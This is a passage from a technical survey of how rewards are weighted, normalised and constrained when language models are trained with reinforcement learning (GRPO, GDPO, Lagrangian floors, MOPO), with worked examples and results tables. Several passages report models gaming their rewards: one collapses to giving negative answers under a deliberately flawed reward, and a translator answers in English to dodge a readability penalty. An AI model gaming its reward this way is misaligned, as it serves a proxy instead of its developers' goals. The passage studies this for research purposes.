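With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, reasoning yields a higher reward than guessing only if the model solves more than 11% of problems. The same weights can therefore favour reasoning in a model that solves 50% of its problems and guessing in one that solves 5%. They can also favour reasoning on some problems in a dataset and guessing on others.

The original version of GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has eight responses to a hard problem, all wrong and two of them short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short responses score 0.1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so each short response has an advantage of about 1.7. With a weight of 0.5, the rewards and the standard deviation are both five times as large, so the advantage is the same. When every response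 in a group is wrong, reducing the brevity weight therefore makes no difference unless it reaches zero. Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for a set of prompts that includes hard ones.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with a deliberately flawed reward. Alongside the reward for correct answers, they rewarded any final answer below zero, although only about 5% of the maths problems have a negative answer. At every weight they tried on the flawed reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, the model eventually gave negative answers almost all the time, though this took longer at smaller weights. Its correctness fell to 2–3%, compared with 31% when it trained on correctness alone.

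### Objectives that stop improving at different times

Weights that suit the start of a run may not suit the rest of it. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on brevity and clarity in separate runs. Its answers were shortest at about step 165, but clearest only after step 240. In the IBM runs, most of the improvement in validity came in the first 150 of 350 steps. Pilot runs had shown that the models learned to write valid calls well before they could reliably choose the right tools, so Abdelaziz and colleagues added the reward for tool names to help with tool choice.

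Whether an objective still affects training after it levels off depends on how its reward works. A fixed length limit stops affecting GRPO once every response meets it. Lu and colleagues instead compared each response's length with the average length of earlier responses. Some responses will usually be shorter than that average, so the reward can continue to favor shorter responses after shortening them has stopped being useful.

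These experiments measured when objectives level off. It is plausible, but only an inference, that this makes weights fail in a new setting. For example, a new model may already write valid tool calls almost every time, so a weight of 0.5 on validity would do very little. A longer run can also change the balance because it leaves more time when only the slower objectives can still improve.

### One weighting for every prompt

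Xu and colleagues object that a weighted sum applies the same weights to every prompt. In their example, which they do not test, giving 90% of the weight to helpfulness and 10% to harmlessness may work well on safe prompts but lead to risky answers on dangerous ones.

Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and harmlessness a weight of 0.1. On a dangerous prompt, complying might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while refusing scores 0 and 1. The weighted reward is then 0.9 for complying and 0.1 for refusing, so the model learns to comply. Reversing the weights fixes this but can cause needless refusals. If a user asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, a good answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 and 1. With the reversed weights, the answer earns 0.82 and the refusal earns 0.9.

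However, putting 30% of the weight on helpfulness favours the right response to both prompts. On the dangerous prompt, refusing scores 0.7 and answering 0.3, while on the cleaning question answering scores 0.86 and refusing 0.7. Xu and colleagues write that a linear combination of the two rewards inevitably reduces the gains on both, but this example shows that their claim is too strong.

If the scores vary more between prompts, it can become impossible to find a single weighting that works for all of them. Suppose the reward model gives the dangerous answer 3 for helpfulness instead of 1. Refusing then wins only if helpfulness has less than 25% of the weight. If the reward model also gives the cleaning answer 0.5 for harmlessness instead of 0.8, answering wins only if helpfulness has more than 33%, so no fixed weighting gets both prompts right.

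The mix of prompts also affects which weights a developer chooses. If the test set contains few dangerous prompts, putting 90% of the weight on helpfulness may look best. The problem shows up only when somebody uses the same weights with a different set of prompts.

### Models that respond differently to the same weights

Two models trained with the same prompts and rewards can have different trade-offs between objectives. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B could give shorter answers without losing accuracy. Its answers averaged 650 tokens with one of their methods for adjusting weights during training, and 831 tokens with fixed weights that favoured accuracy. Accuracy was 83.6% in both cases. When they trained Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same objectives, shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy. A weight on brevity that doesn't reduce Qwen3-8B's accuracy could therefore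 make these models worse at maths. Lu and colleagues suspect that pre-training had left the two models with little room to improve, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn some of the objectives.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, and used programs to score each diagram's syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. They weighted the three scores equally or gave one score three times the weight of each other score. The table shows the results for models that had first gone through SFT. The test set had 105 descriptions, and the syntax scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

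| Weights | Llama: syntax | Llama: valid diagrams | Qwen: syntax | Qwen: valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 102 | 0.888 | 101 |
| Triple on syntax | 0.662 | 82 | 0.881 | 99 |
| Triple on readability | 0.871 | 82 | 0.812 | 102 |
| Triple on faithfulness | 0.801 | 38 | 0.816 | 92 |

Tripling the weight on syntax cut Llama's syntax score by more than a quarter but hardly changed Qwen's. The effect of the weights also depended on whether the model had gone through SFT first. With triple weight on faithfulness, Llama produced only 38 valid diagrams after SFT but 93 without it, more than with any other weighting tried without SFT.

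Some of these differences may be due to chance. Rombach and colleagues implemented equal weighting in two mathematically equivalent ways, and Llama's syntax score after SFT was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. Without SFT, the two scores were 0.664 and 0.839. Tripling the syntax weight lowered the score to 0.662, a drop much larger than the 0.057 gap after SFT, but many of the other differences are not much larger than that gap.

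Li and colleagues also trained two sizes of model with the flawed reward for negative answers, using a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers. Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of test problems within four attempts, almost as many as the 63.4% it solved after training on correctness alone. Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved only 4.0% of the problems, compared with 48.1% after training on correctness alone. A developer who had checked these weights only on the larger model would have had no warning of this collapse. The larger model might still have collapsed with more training, since a small weight can delay the collapse. Li and colleagues designed this reward to be easy to exploit, so the result does not show how often ordinary weights fail in the same way.

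### Where weights do carry over

Some rewards work well over a wide range of weights. *ProSR* (2026) uses two penalties to train a vision-language model in spatial reasoning, and the average benchmark score stayed between 68.5 and 69.3 as either penalty's weight varied from 0.05 to 0.2. By contrast, in *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which trains a model to reason about videos, output length fell steadily as the weight on brevity rose. The average was 1,180 tokens with no weight on brevity and 846 when brevity and the task had equal weight. Each sweep covers a single training setup, so neither tests transfer, but a weight is more likely to work in a new setup if its exact value matters little.

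Researchers have tested transfer more often for task shares, with mixed results. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that shares chosen on small models often fail on larger ones or on different data. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, was found on an 8-billion-parameter model and also worked on a 16-billion-parameter model, where it beat a hand-tuned mixture. *DaMo* (2025) predicts how well a model will perform after fine-tuning on a given mixture. Its predictions, fitted on one multimodal model, generally correlated above 0.75 with the results on other models. Recalibrating them with 20 training samples from each new model led to better mixtures.

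Approximate settings may carry over better than exact ones. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies how to divide an annotation budget between SFT and RL. The exact best split on a small model was not always the best on a larger one, but the range of nearly optimal splits transferred much more reliably. A developer could therefore use a small model to narrow the range and run only a few trials on the large one.

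## Normalising rewards and making one depend on another

The effect of a weight depends on how much its reward varies and how easily the model can earn it. Liu and colleagues' GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) rescales the rewards to vary by the same amount before applying the weights. They also tested conditional rewards, where a response earns the easy reward only if it also earns the hard one. This directly stops the easy reward from crowding out the hard one. Normalisation solves the problem of scale but adds hidden weights of its own. Later comparisons of GDPO and GRPO have conflicting results.

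### What GRPO's formula leaves out

When GRPO samples G responses to a prompt, it first adds up each response's rewards to get a total R. The advantage of response j is then

A_j = (R_j − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The standard deviation doubles to 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. GRPO therefore reinforces the better response equally strongly in both cases. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Dividing by G gives −1 and 1 in both cases.)

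This loss comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the advantages would be −0.5 and 0.5 in one case and −1 and 1 in the other. Adding the rewards also discards information about which reward each response earned. Suppose a model gives four responses to a maths problem. Two have the right format but a wrong answer, one has the right answer in the wrong format, and one has neither. The first three have a total of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO always treats responses with equal totals alike, while normalising each reward separately generally does not.

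### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO starts by computing an advantage for each reward k within the group:

A_k,j = (r_k,j − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

It then adds these up with the developer's weights:

A_j = w₁A₁,j + w₂A₂,j + …

Finally, it subtracts the average of A over the whole batch of prompts and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The average is already zero, so this step only rescales the advantages. The rescaling keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it.

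In the example with totals of 0 and 2, the better response now gets 0.71 from each reward, or 1.41 before the batch step. With totals of 0 and 1, the better response still gets 0.71. Among the four maths responses, the correct answer gets 0.63 and each well-formatted wrong answer gets 0.37. The correct answer scores higher because fewer responses in that group were correct than well formatted, and under GDPO a well-formatted wrong answer would have scored higher if the reverse were true.

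GDPO does not preserve every distinction. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so every total is 1. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so this group provides no training signal under GDPO either, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages.

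In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalising each reward within its group, without the batch step. They proved that if K rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the normalised advantage is 1/√K. Under GRPO, the correlation is proportional to the reward's standard deviation, so the most variable reward dominates. They also showed that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the ranking of responses under MO-GRPO. A developer who switches from a correctness score between −3 and 3 to one between 0 and 1 can therefore keep the same weights.

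Their translation experiment shows how a model can exploit a dominant reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward penalised difficult Japanese words, and the model trained with GRPO sometimes avoided them by answering in English. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time. With separate normalisation, the figure was 68.8%.

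### How GDPO compared with GRPO

Liu and colleagues' most careful test is on tool calling. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on about 4,000 examples for 100 steps, and repeated each run five times. On the Berkeley benchmark BFCL-v3, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its rate of correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%.

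They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a version that distinguishes reward totals of 1 and 2. The smaller model's accuracy was 29.3%, but none of its responses had the correct format, probably because the correctness reward has a much wider range than the format reward. When responses tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies their difference in format. Without the division, that difference produces only a small update.

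Removing the division failed in tool calling but has worked better than keeping it in other settings. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement without it when rewards grade quality on a scale. With the division, a group that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 gets the same advantages as one that scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the quality gap is ten times as large. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a model learned to write code for AMD's graphics chips, earning 0.4 if the code compiled, another 1.0 if it was correct, and up to 1.5 more for speed. Training collapsed with the division but was stable without it.

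In the maths experiment with the length limit, Liu and colleagues trained three models with both GDPO and GRPO and compared the results on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was also more accurate in ten, while GRPO was more accurate in four, each time by less than a percentage point, and one was a tie. The largest gap was on AIME, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. In the GRPO run, the model's correctness reward had started to fall after about 400 steps. All three models were less accurate on AIME after training with either method than they had been before.

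For coding, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn, and a reward for running without errors.

| Benchmark | Tests passed: GRPO | Tests passed: GDPO | Too long: GRPO | Too long: GDPO | Bugs: GRPO | Bugs: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 68.1% | 67.8% | 11.2% | 8.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
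| CodeContests | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 15.8% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 69.5% | 69.4% | 16.9% | 13.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| TACO | 44.4% | 45.1% | 14.7% | 10.6% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

GDPO did better on length and bugs, but it passed more tests on only one of the four benchmarks. It had passed more on all four when Liu and colleagues left out the reward for running without errors. Even with GDPO's separate normalisation, adding that reward lowered the bug rate on every benchmark but also lowered the share of tests passed, from 48.4% to 45.1% on TACO.

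### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Lowering the weight on the plain length reward had done little, so Liu and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their general rule sets a response's reward r_k to zero unless another reward r_l reaches a threshold t. In the maths task, a response earns the length reward only if it is short enough and correct.

Suppose correctness has weight 1 and length has weight w, and the length reward applies only to correct answers. A wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 1 + w. This ranking holds for every positive w. A quick guess that is always wrong scores 0, however rarely careful reasoning succeeds. If every response in a group is wrong, all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, whereas with the plain reward it would have learned to be brief.

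The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B with the conditional length reward. (The model scored 55.4% on AIME before training.)

| Method | Length weight | Accuracy, AIME | Too long, AIME | Accuracy, all five | Too long, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% | 17.1% |
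| GRPO | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO | 0.75 | 56.0% | 31.9% | 70.4% | 12.1% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 57.7% | 32.1% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

With equal weights, GDPO was 4.4 points more accurate than GRPO on AIME and had fewer than half as many overlong answers. Halving GRPO's length weight let it match GDPO's average accuracy of 70.4%, but 17.1% of its answers were then too long, compared with 4.9% of GDPO's.

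The weights also had a more predictable effect than with the plain reward. Each reduction in the length weight led to more overlong answers on AIME. With GRPO the increase was fairly even, but with GDPO almost all of it came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75. A developer who wanted 20% of answers to be overlong would still have had to search that interval for the right weight.

The conditional reward does not encourage the model to be brief on problems it cannot solve, which probably explains why 12.3% of GDPO's answers on AIME were too long, compared with 0.2% under the plain reward. Developers also have to decide which objective comes first. That is easy for correctness and brevity, but harmlessness matters in incorrect answers too, so it would make little sense to reward it only in correct ones.

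A similar condition can apply to whole prompts. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion language models, which can generate several tokens at once, to be both accurate and fast. When every response to a prompt was wrong, the responses differed only in speed, so training on that prompt could reward fast wrong answers. *LightningRL* therefore kept only prompts with at least one correct response and enough variation in speed. It also normalised the two rewards separately, which left fewer near-ties between responses and made training steadier.

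*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from RL runs, recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness instead of normalising them alongside it. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that used conditional rewards and a single total. The book attributes the plain version's failure to the correctness signal being diluted by the other rewards, of which there were five in total including correctness. But one of the other variants was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four failures are weak evidence against normalisation itself.

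### The weights hidden in the standard deviation

Normalising each reward separately changes the rewards' weights, even though it treats every reward in the same way. Dividing reward k by its standard deviation σ_k turns its weight from w_k into w_k/σ_k. The hidden factor 1/σ_k differs between prompts and changes as the model learns.

If a response earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the normalised reward is then √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure.

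| Chance of earning the reward | Hidden factor | Value of a success | Value of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.33 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 0.10 | −9.95 |

GDPO therefore magnifies a reward that the model almost always earns five times as much as one it earns half the time. Small groups limit this magnification. In a group of 16 with one failure, the factor is only 4.1, and with no failures the reward has no effect on the update.

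Even after normalisation, a reward the model almost always earns has less influence than one it earns half the time, because most responses get the same score. Without division by the standard deviation, the average push towards success is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and is 25 times as large at 50% as at 99%. With the division, it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) and is 5 times as large.

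It is also possible to work out what GDPO maximises. The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is exactly the hidden factor. With large groups, and leaving out the batch step, GDPO's updates on a prompt therefore increase

w₁ · 2·arcsin(√p₁) + w₂ · 2·arcsin(√p₂) + …

while an ordinary weighted sum would increase w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …. With equal weights, raising format compliance from 98% to 100% is worth as much to GDPO as raising correctness from 50% to 64%. In the ordinary sum, it is worth only as much as raising correctness from 50% to 52%.

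Whether this helps depends on the reward. If one response in 16 is dangerous, a developer may well want a strong penalty for it, and normalisation gives that response −3.9 on the safety reward. But a trivial formatting slip gets the same −3.9. If a learned reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good responses, normalisation also magnifies that noise. (Developers can instead calibrate each reward's scale in advance, so that it does not depend on the current group.)

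GRPO divides every reward in a group by the same number, which keeps their balance within that group but changes the balance between prompts. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example in which the division also changes the direction of the update on a single prompt. Three responses are equally likely and score 0, 1 and 3, and the model samples two at a time. The middle response scores below the average of 1.33, so without the division it becomes less likely. With the division, the update depends only on which of the two sampled responses scores higher. The middle response scores higher than one of the others and lower than the other, so on average the update neither favours nor penalises it.

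### Later comparisons and variants

The most striking result against GDPO is in *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 39.0% with GRPO on the summed rewards but 13.4% with GDPO, below the untrained model's 25.8%. Nearly 98% of the GDPO-trained model's answers were within the length limit. Qwen3-8B-Base showed the same pattern, with 46.3% for GRPO and 14.7% for GDPO.

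Separate normalisation alone cannot explain this collapse, because a version without GDPO's batch step reached 38.8% on the smaller model. The cause may be the batch step or some detail of the implementation. However, Liu and colleagues had found that leaving out the batch step could make training fail, so the two sets of experiments suggest opposite effects of that step.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained a different ranking in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on correctness and length, using several random seeds. Over four maths benchmarks, GRPO averaged 33.2%, GDPO 42.6% and DVAO 40.0%. The untrained model averaged 47.8%, although its answers were more than four times as long as GDPO's. Only their own method scored higher, at 49.9%.

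That method aims to correct GDPO's treatment of nearly mastered rewards. It multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's current average as a fraction of its range and γ sets the strength of the discount. If every prompt has a 99% success rate and γ is 0.75, this multiplier is about 0.03. With GDPO's hidden factor of 10, the reward's weight becomes about a third of its nominal value.

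In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to describe the opposite problem. They used GDPO to train a model that evaluates other models' answers, and its format reward levelled off after about 50 steps. They argue that a reward stops contributing once it levels off, and that fixed weights cannot shift its influence to harder rewards. Both descriptions can be right, because a mastered reward contributes nothing in groups where every response earns it but has a large effect in the few groups where one response fails.

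Two other variants change the size of the updates without changing the balance between rewards. DVAO multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation, which cancels GDPO's division, and then divides the weighted total by the weighted sum of the standard deviations. Within a group, the relative advantages are therefore the same as GRPO's. DVAO, which drops GDPO's reweighting, had the best result in Jiang and colleagues' tests on the smaller model, reaching 42.2% with 99.9% of answers within the limit.

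In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) also keep the plain weighted sum, but divide it by a number based on the correlations between the rewards. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards. GDPO's average score over four coding benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. CorrGRPO scored higher than the better of the two at every size, by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

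Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GD²PO* that GDPO has a different weakness: a response that does well on one reward and badly on another can get an advantage near zero. They therefore discard either every response whose normalised rewards differ in sign or only those whose normalised rewards largely cancel out. They also make smaller updates on prompts where they discarded many responses.

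They repeated their tool-calling runs five times. With two rewards, correctness and length, GDPO beat GRPO on only one of three models, by 0.3 points. With format as a third reward, GDPO won on all three, by 7.6, 0.1 and 3.8 points. Their better variant scored 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than GDPO with two rewards and 0.5 to 2.1 points higher with three, but most of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Tool calling may also be too easy a task to show differences between the methods, since *SAW* (2026) reports that GDPO ended at similar reward levels on it with and without adaptive weights.

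Discarding conflicting responses has a further drawback when the rewards express different values. In the GD²PO experiments, the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards conflicted throughout training, while the conflicts in tool calling often faded. The two weights should determine what the model learns from a helpful but harmful response, but the strict version of the filter removes such responses, so the weights are never applied to them.

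## Setting minimum levels in place of weights

Normalisation puts rewards on a common scale, but somebody still has to decide how much each one counts. It is often easier to say how much is enough. A developer may have no idea what weight harmlessness should get against helpfulness, and still be sure that at most 1% of answers should be harmful. Constrained optimisation uses such a requirement directly. Training maximises one objective while the others stay above minimum levels, or floors. With two rewards and a KL penalty, the problem is to maximise

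J₁(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to J₂(π) ≥ b

where J₁ and J₂ are the policy's average rewards and b is the floor. (A limit on a cost, something the developer wants less of, is a floor on its negative.) In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this to the language model Alpaca-7B, with one reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. After three rounds of training, human evaluators judged the model both more helpful and less harmful.

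### How the algorithm finds the weight

The standard method gives the floor a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, and forms the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J₁(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · (J₂(π) − b)

Training searches for the policy with the highest L, where λ is set for each policy to make L as low as possible. If a policy misses the floor, the last bracket is negative, so raising λ lowers L without limit, which rules the policy out. For a policy that meets the floor, L is lowest when the last term is zero, which leaves the original objective.

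Now hold λ fixed. The part −λb is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises J₁ + λJ₂ − β · KL. That is a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the first reward and λ on the second. The multiplier is therefore a weight that the algorithm finds, by repeating the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (b − J₂(π)))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the policy is below the floor and falls while it is above. At the solution, either the policy sits exactly on the floor or λ is zero, because the policy would have met the floor anyway.

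*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows the same thing without any training. Its method generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harm. Average harm exceeded the limit when λ was below the calculated multiplier. With a higher λ, the responses met the limit but gave up more helpfulness than the limit required.

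The multiplier method relies on the policy being able to mix responses. Suppose the policy must always give the same one of the three earlier responses, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). A floor of 0.3 on the second reward then makes C the best choice, but the multiplier method cannot find it because no weighted sum of the rewards is highest at C. For policies that choose at random, a floor, like Tchebycheff scalarisation, adds no new points to the Pareto front and only gives control over which point the policy reaches.

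### A floor of 0.3, worked through

In a version of the example without C, the reference model gives A and B equally often, and β = 0.1. Without the floor, the policy would almost always give A. The floor requires the second reward to average at least 0.3, so the policy must give B at least 30% of the time, and the solution is 70% A and 30% B.

The multiplier follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. A's weighted reward is 1 and B's is λ, so the odds of A over B are exp((1 − λ)/0.1). Setting these odds to 7 to 3 gives λ = 1 − 0.1 · ln(7/3) = 0.915.

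If the first reward doubles, so that A scores 2, the floor still requires 30% B and the policy stays the same. The odds of A over B are now exp((2 − λ)/0.1), so the multiplier rises from 0.915 to 1.915. A developer who had found 0.915 by hand and kept it would get B about once in 50,000 responses. The table gives the multiplier for other floors.

| Floor on the second reward | Share of A | Multiplier | Multiplier if the first reward doubles |
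|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.780 | 1.780 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.915 | 1.915 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.220 | 2.220 |

The floor has the same effect here because only the other reward changed. If the second reward doubles instead, a floor of 0.3 requires only 15% B. Adding 0.3 to every score on the second reward leaves the floor with no effect. This matters for learned reward models, whose scores have no natural zero.

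*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by stating each requirement as a rate. Each response gets a 1 if it breaks a rule and a 0 if it does not, so limiting the average to 0.01 means that at most 1% of responses may break the rule.

They also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can interfere with the multipliers. If the responses in a group differ only in whether they break the rule, doubling the multiplier doesn't change the update. Lowering the brevity weight had no effect in groups without a correct answer for the same reason. In other groups, raising one multiplier usually reduces the effect of the main reward and of every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each reward and cost separately, then apply the multipliers. In tests on a grid game, driving and maths, this kept the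 policy closer to the limits. Separate normalisation still adds hidden weights, as it does in GDPO, but they should matter less here because the multiplier keeps changing until the policy meets the limit.

### When the multiplier keeps moving

The step size η also affects whether the multiplier settles. In the example, suppose λ starts at 0 and the developer finds the best policy again after every update. With η = 0.5, λ comes within 0.001 of 0.915 after eight updates. With η = 1, it overshoots and never settles, and the share of B ends up alternating between about 17% and 43%. The average is the required 30%, but the developer releases only one policy, which might give B only 17% of the time.

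Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that the usual methods guarantee only this kind of average convergence. Their method reduces the oscillations by correcting each update of the policy and the multiplier with a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum if it can represent any probability distribution, and that a neural network's final policy comes close to the optimum.

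How well multipliers work also depends on the model. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained models to give accurate, short and clear answers to maths problems, and compared nine existing ways of combining the rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the Lagrangian method ended with 44% accuracy and fixed weights with about 36%. But the Lagrangian method's accuracy had fallen by at least 10 points from its peak, and its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 42%. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the Lagrangian method improved all three objectives together, while fixed weights lost accuracy.

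### Keeping each reward within its useful range

A reward model only approximates what people want, and raising its score past a certain point makes the responses worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. A developer who trains on one reward can stop at that point, but several rewards may reach it at different times. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to hold each reward at its own stopping point.

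They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's line matched the real one in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other was 1 if a classifier found that both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. In place of human ratings, they used the average of six automatic measures of text quality and variety.

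To find the stopping points, they first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and both times the evaluation score rose and then fell. But the two rewards are correlated, so the best level of one depends on the other. They fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards and took its highest point, at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These joint targets worked better than the peaks from the two separate runs.

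The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both rewards exactly at their targets, with no weights set by hand. A reward may have to come down as well as go up, so its multiplier can be negative, and the method keeps it between −1 and 1. Another version treats the targets only as minimums and keeps the multipliers between 0 and 1.

Over five runs each, both versions scored higher on evaluation than training with fixed weights. The comparison was fair in that the fixed weights were the best of ten settings, and finding the targets also took ten runs. The version with exact targets scored slightly higher than the other, perhaps because the other let the intent reward rise past its useful level. A further version maximised the rewards while capping them at their targets. Its multipliers swung widely and it did worse, probably because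 maximising the rewards conflicted with the caps.

Fixed weights can also be tuned too closely to the length of a run. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, the version with exact targets was more stable than fixed weights. One of the three runs with exact targets still became unstable at about twice the normal length, and its METEOR score fell below the target.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower, while setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets during a single, longer run, by moving them towards values with better evaluation scores. With three rewards, this search outperformed fixed weights and took one third as many training steps, counting the 15 runs used to tune the weights.

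These experiments show that multipliers can hold rewards at chosen levels, but provide only weak evidence of how large the benefit is. The model was small, and Moskovitz and colleagues chose the evaluation measure because it showed over-optimisation and did not try to match it to human judgement.

### Floors on how often a response wins

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply constraints without a reward model. Their method, MOPO, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, learns from pairs of responses. For each objective, a label records which response in the pair is better. Let p(y) be the probability that response y beats one from a fixed comparison policy on the main objective, and q(y) the same probability on a second objective. MOPO solves

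maximise E[p(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[q(y)] ≥ b

where τ plays the role of β. A floor of 0.4 means that the policy's responses should win at least 40% of the time on the second objective. A win rate has a fixed scale, though it also depends on the comparison policy. For a given multiplier, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((p(y) + λq(y))/τ)

so MOPO, too, optimises a weighted sum, in this case of win rates.

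In each training step, MOPO first makes a deliberately low estimate of the second win rate, since a limited dataset could make the policy look safer than it is. It then raises λ if this estimate is below the floor and lowers λ if it is above. Finally, it trains the model to imitate the responses in the dataset, emphasizing each one according to the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) from the formula. The model does not need to generate new responses during training.

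In practice, MOPO updates the floor b at regular intervals instead of having the developer fix it. Each time, it replaces the reference with a recent version of the policy and resets b to a set fraction of the win rate that an earlier version achieved. This keeps the floor achievable but weakens the guarantee, because the floor can fall with each reset. With a fraction of 0.9, a win rate of 50% leads to a floor of 45%, and if the policy falls to that level, the next floor is 40.5%.

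Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on models ranging in size from phi-1.5 to Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average helpfulness and harmlessness scores from separate reward models, on a normalised scale. RiC and PARM take the user's preferences as an input, and their scores are the best over the preferences tried.

| Model | RiC | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
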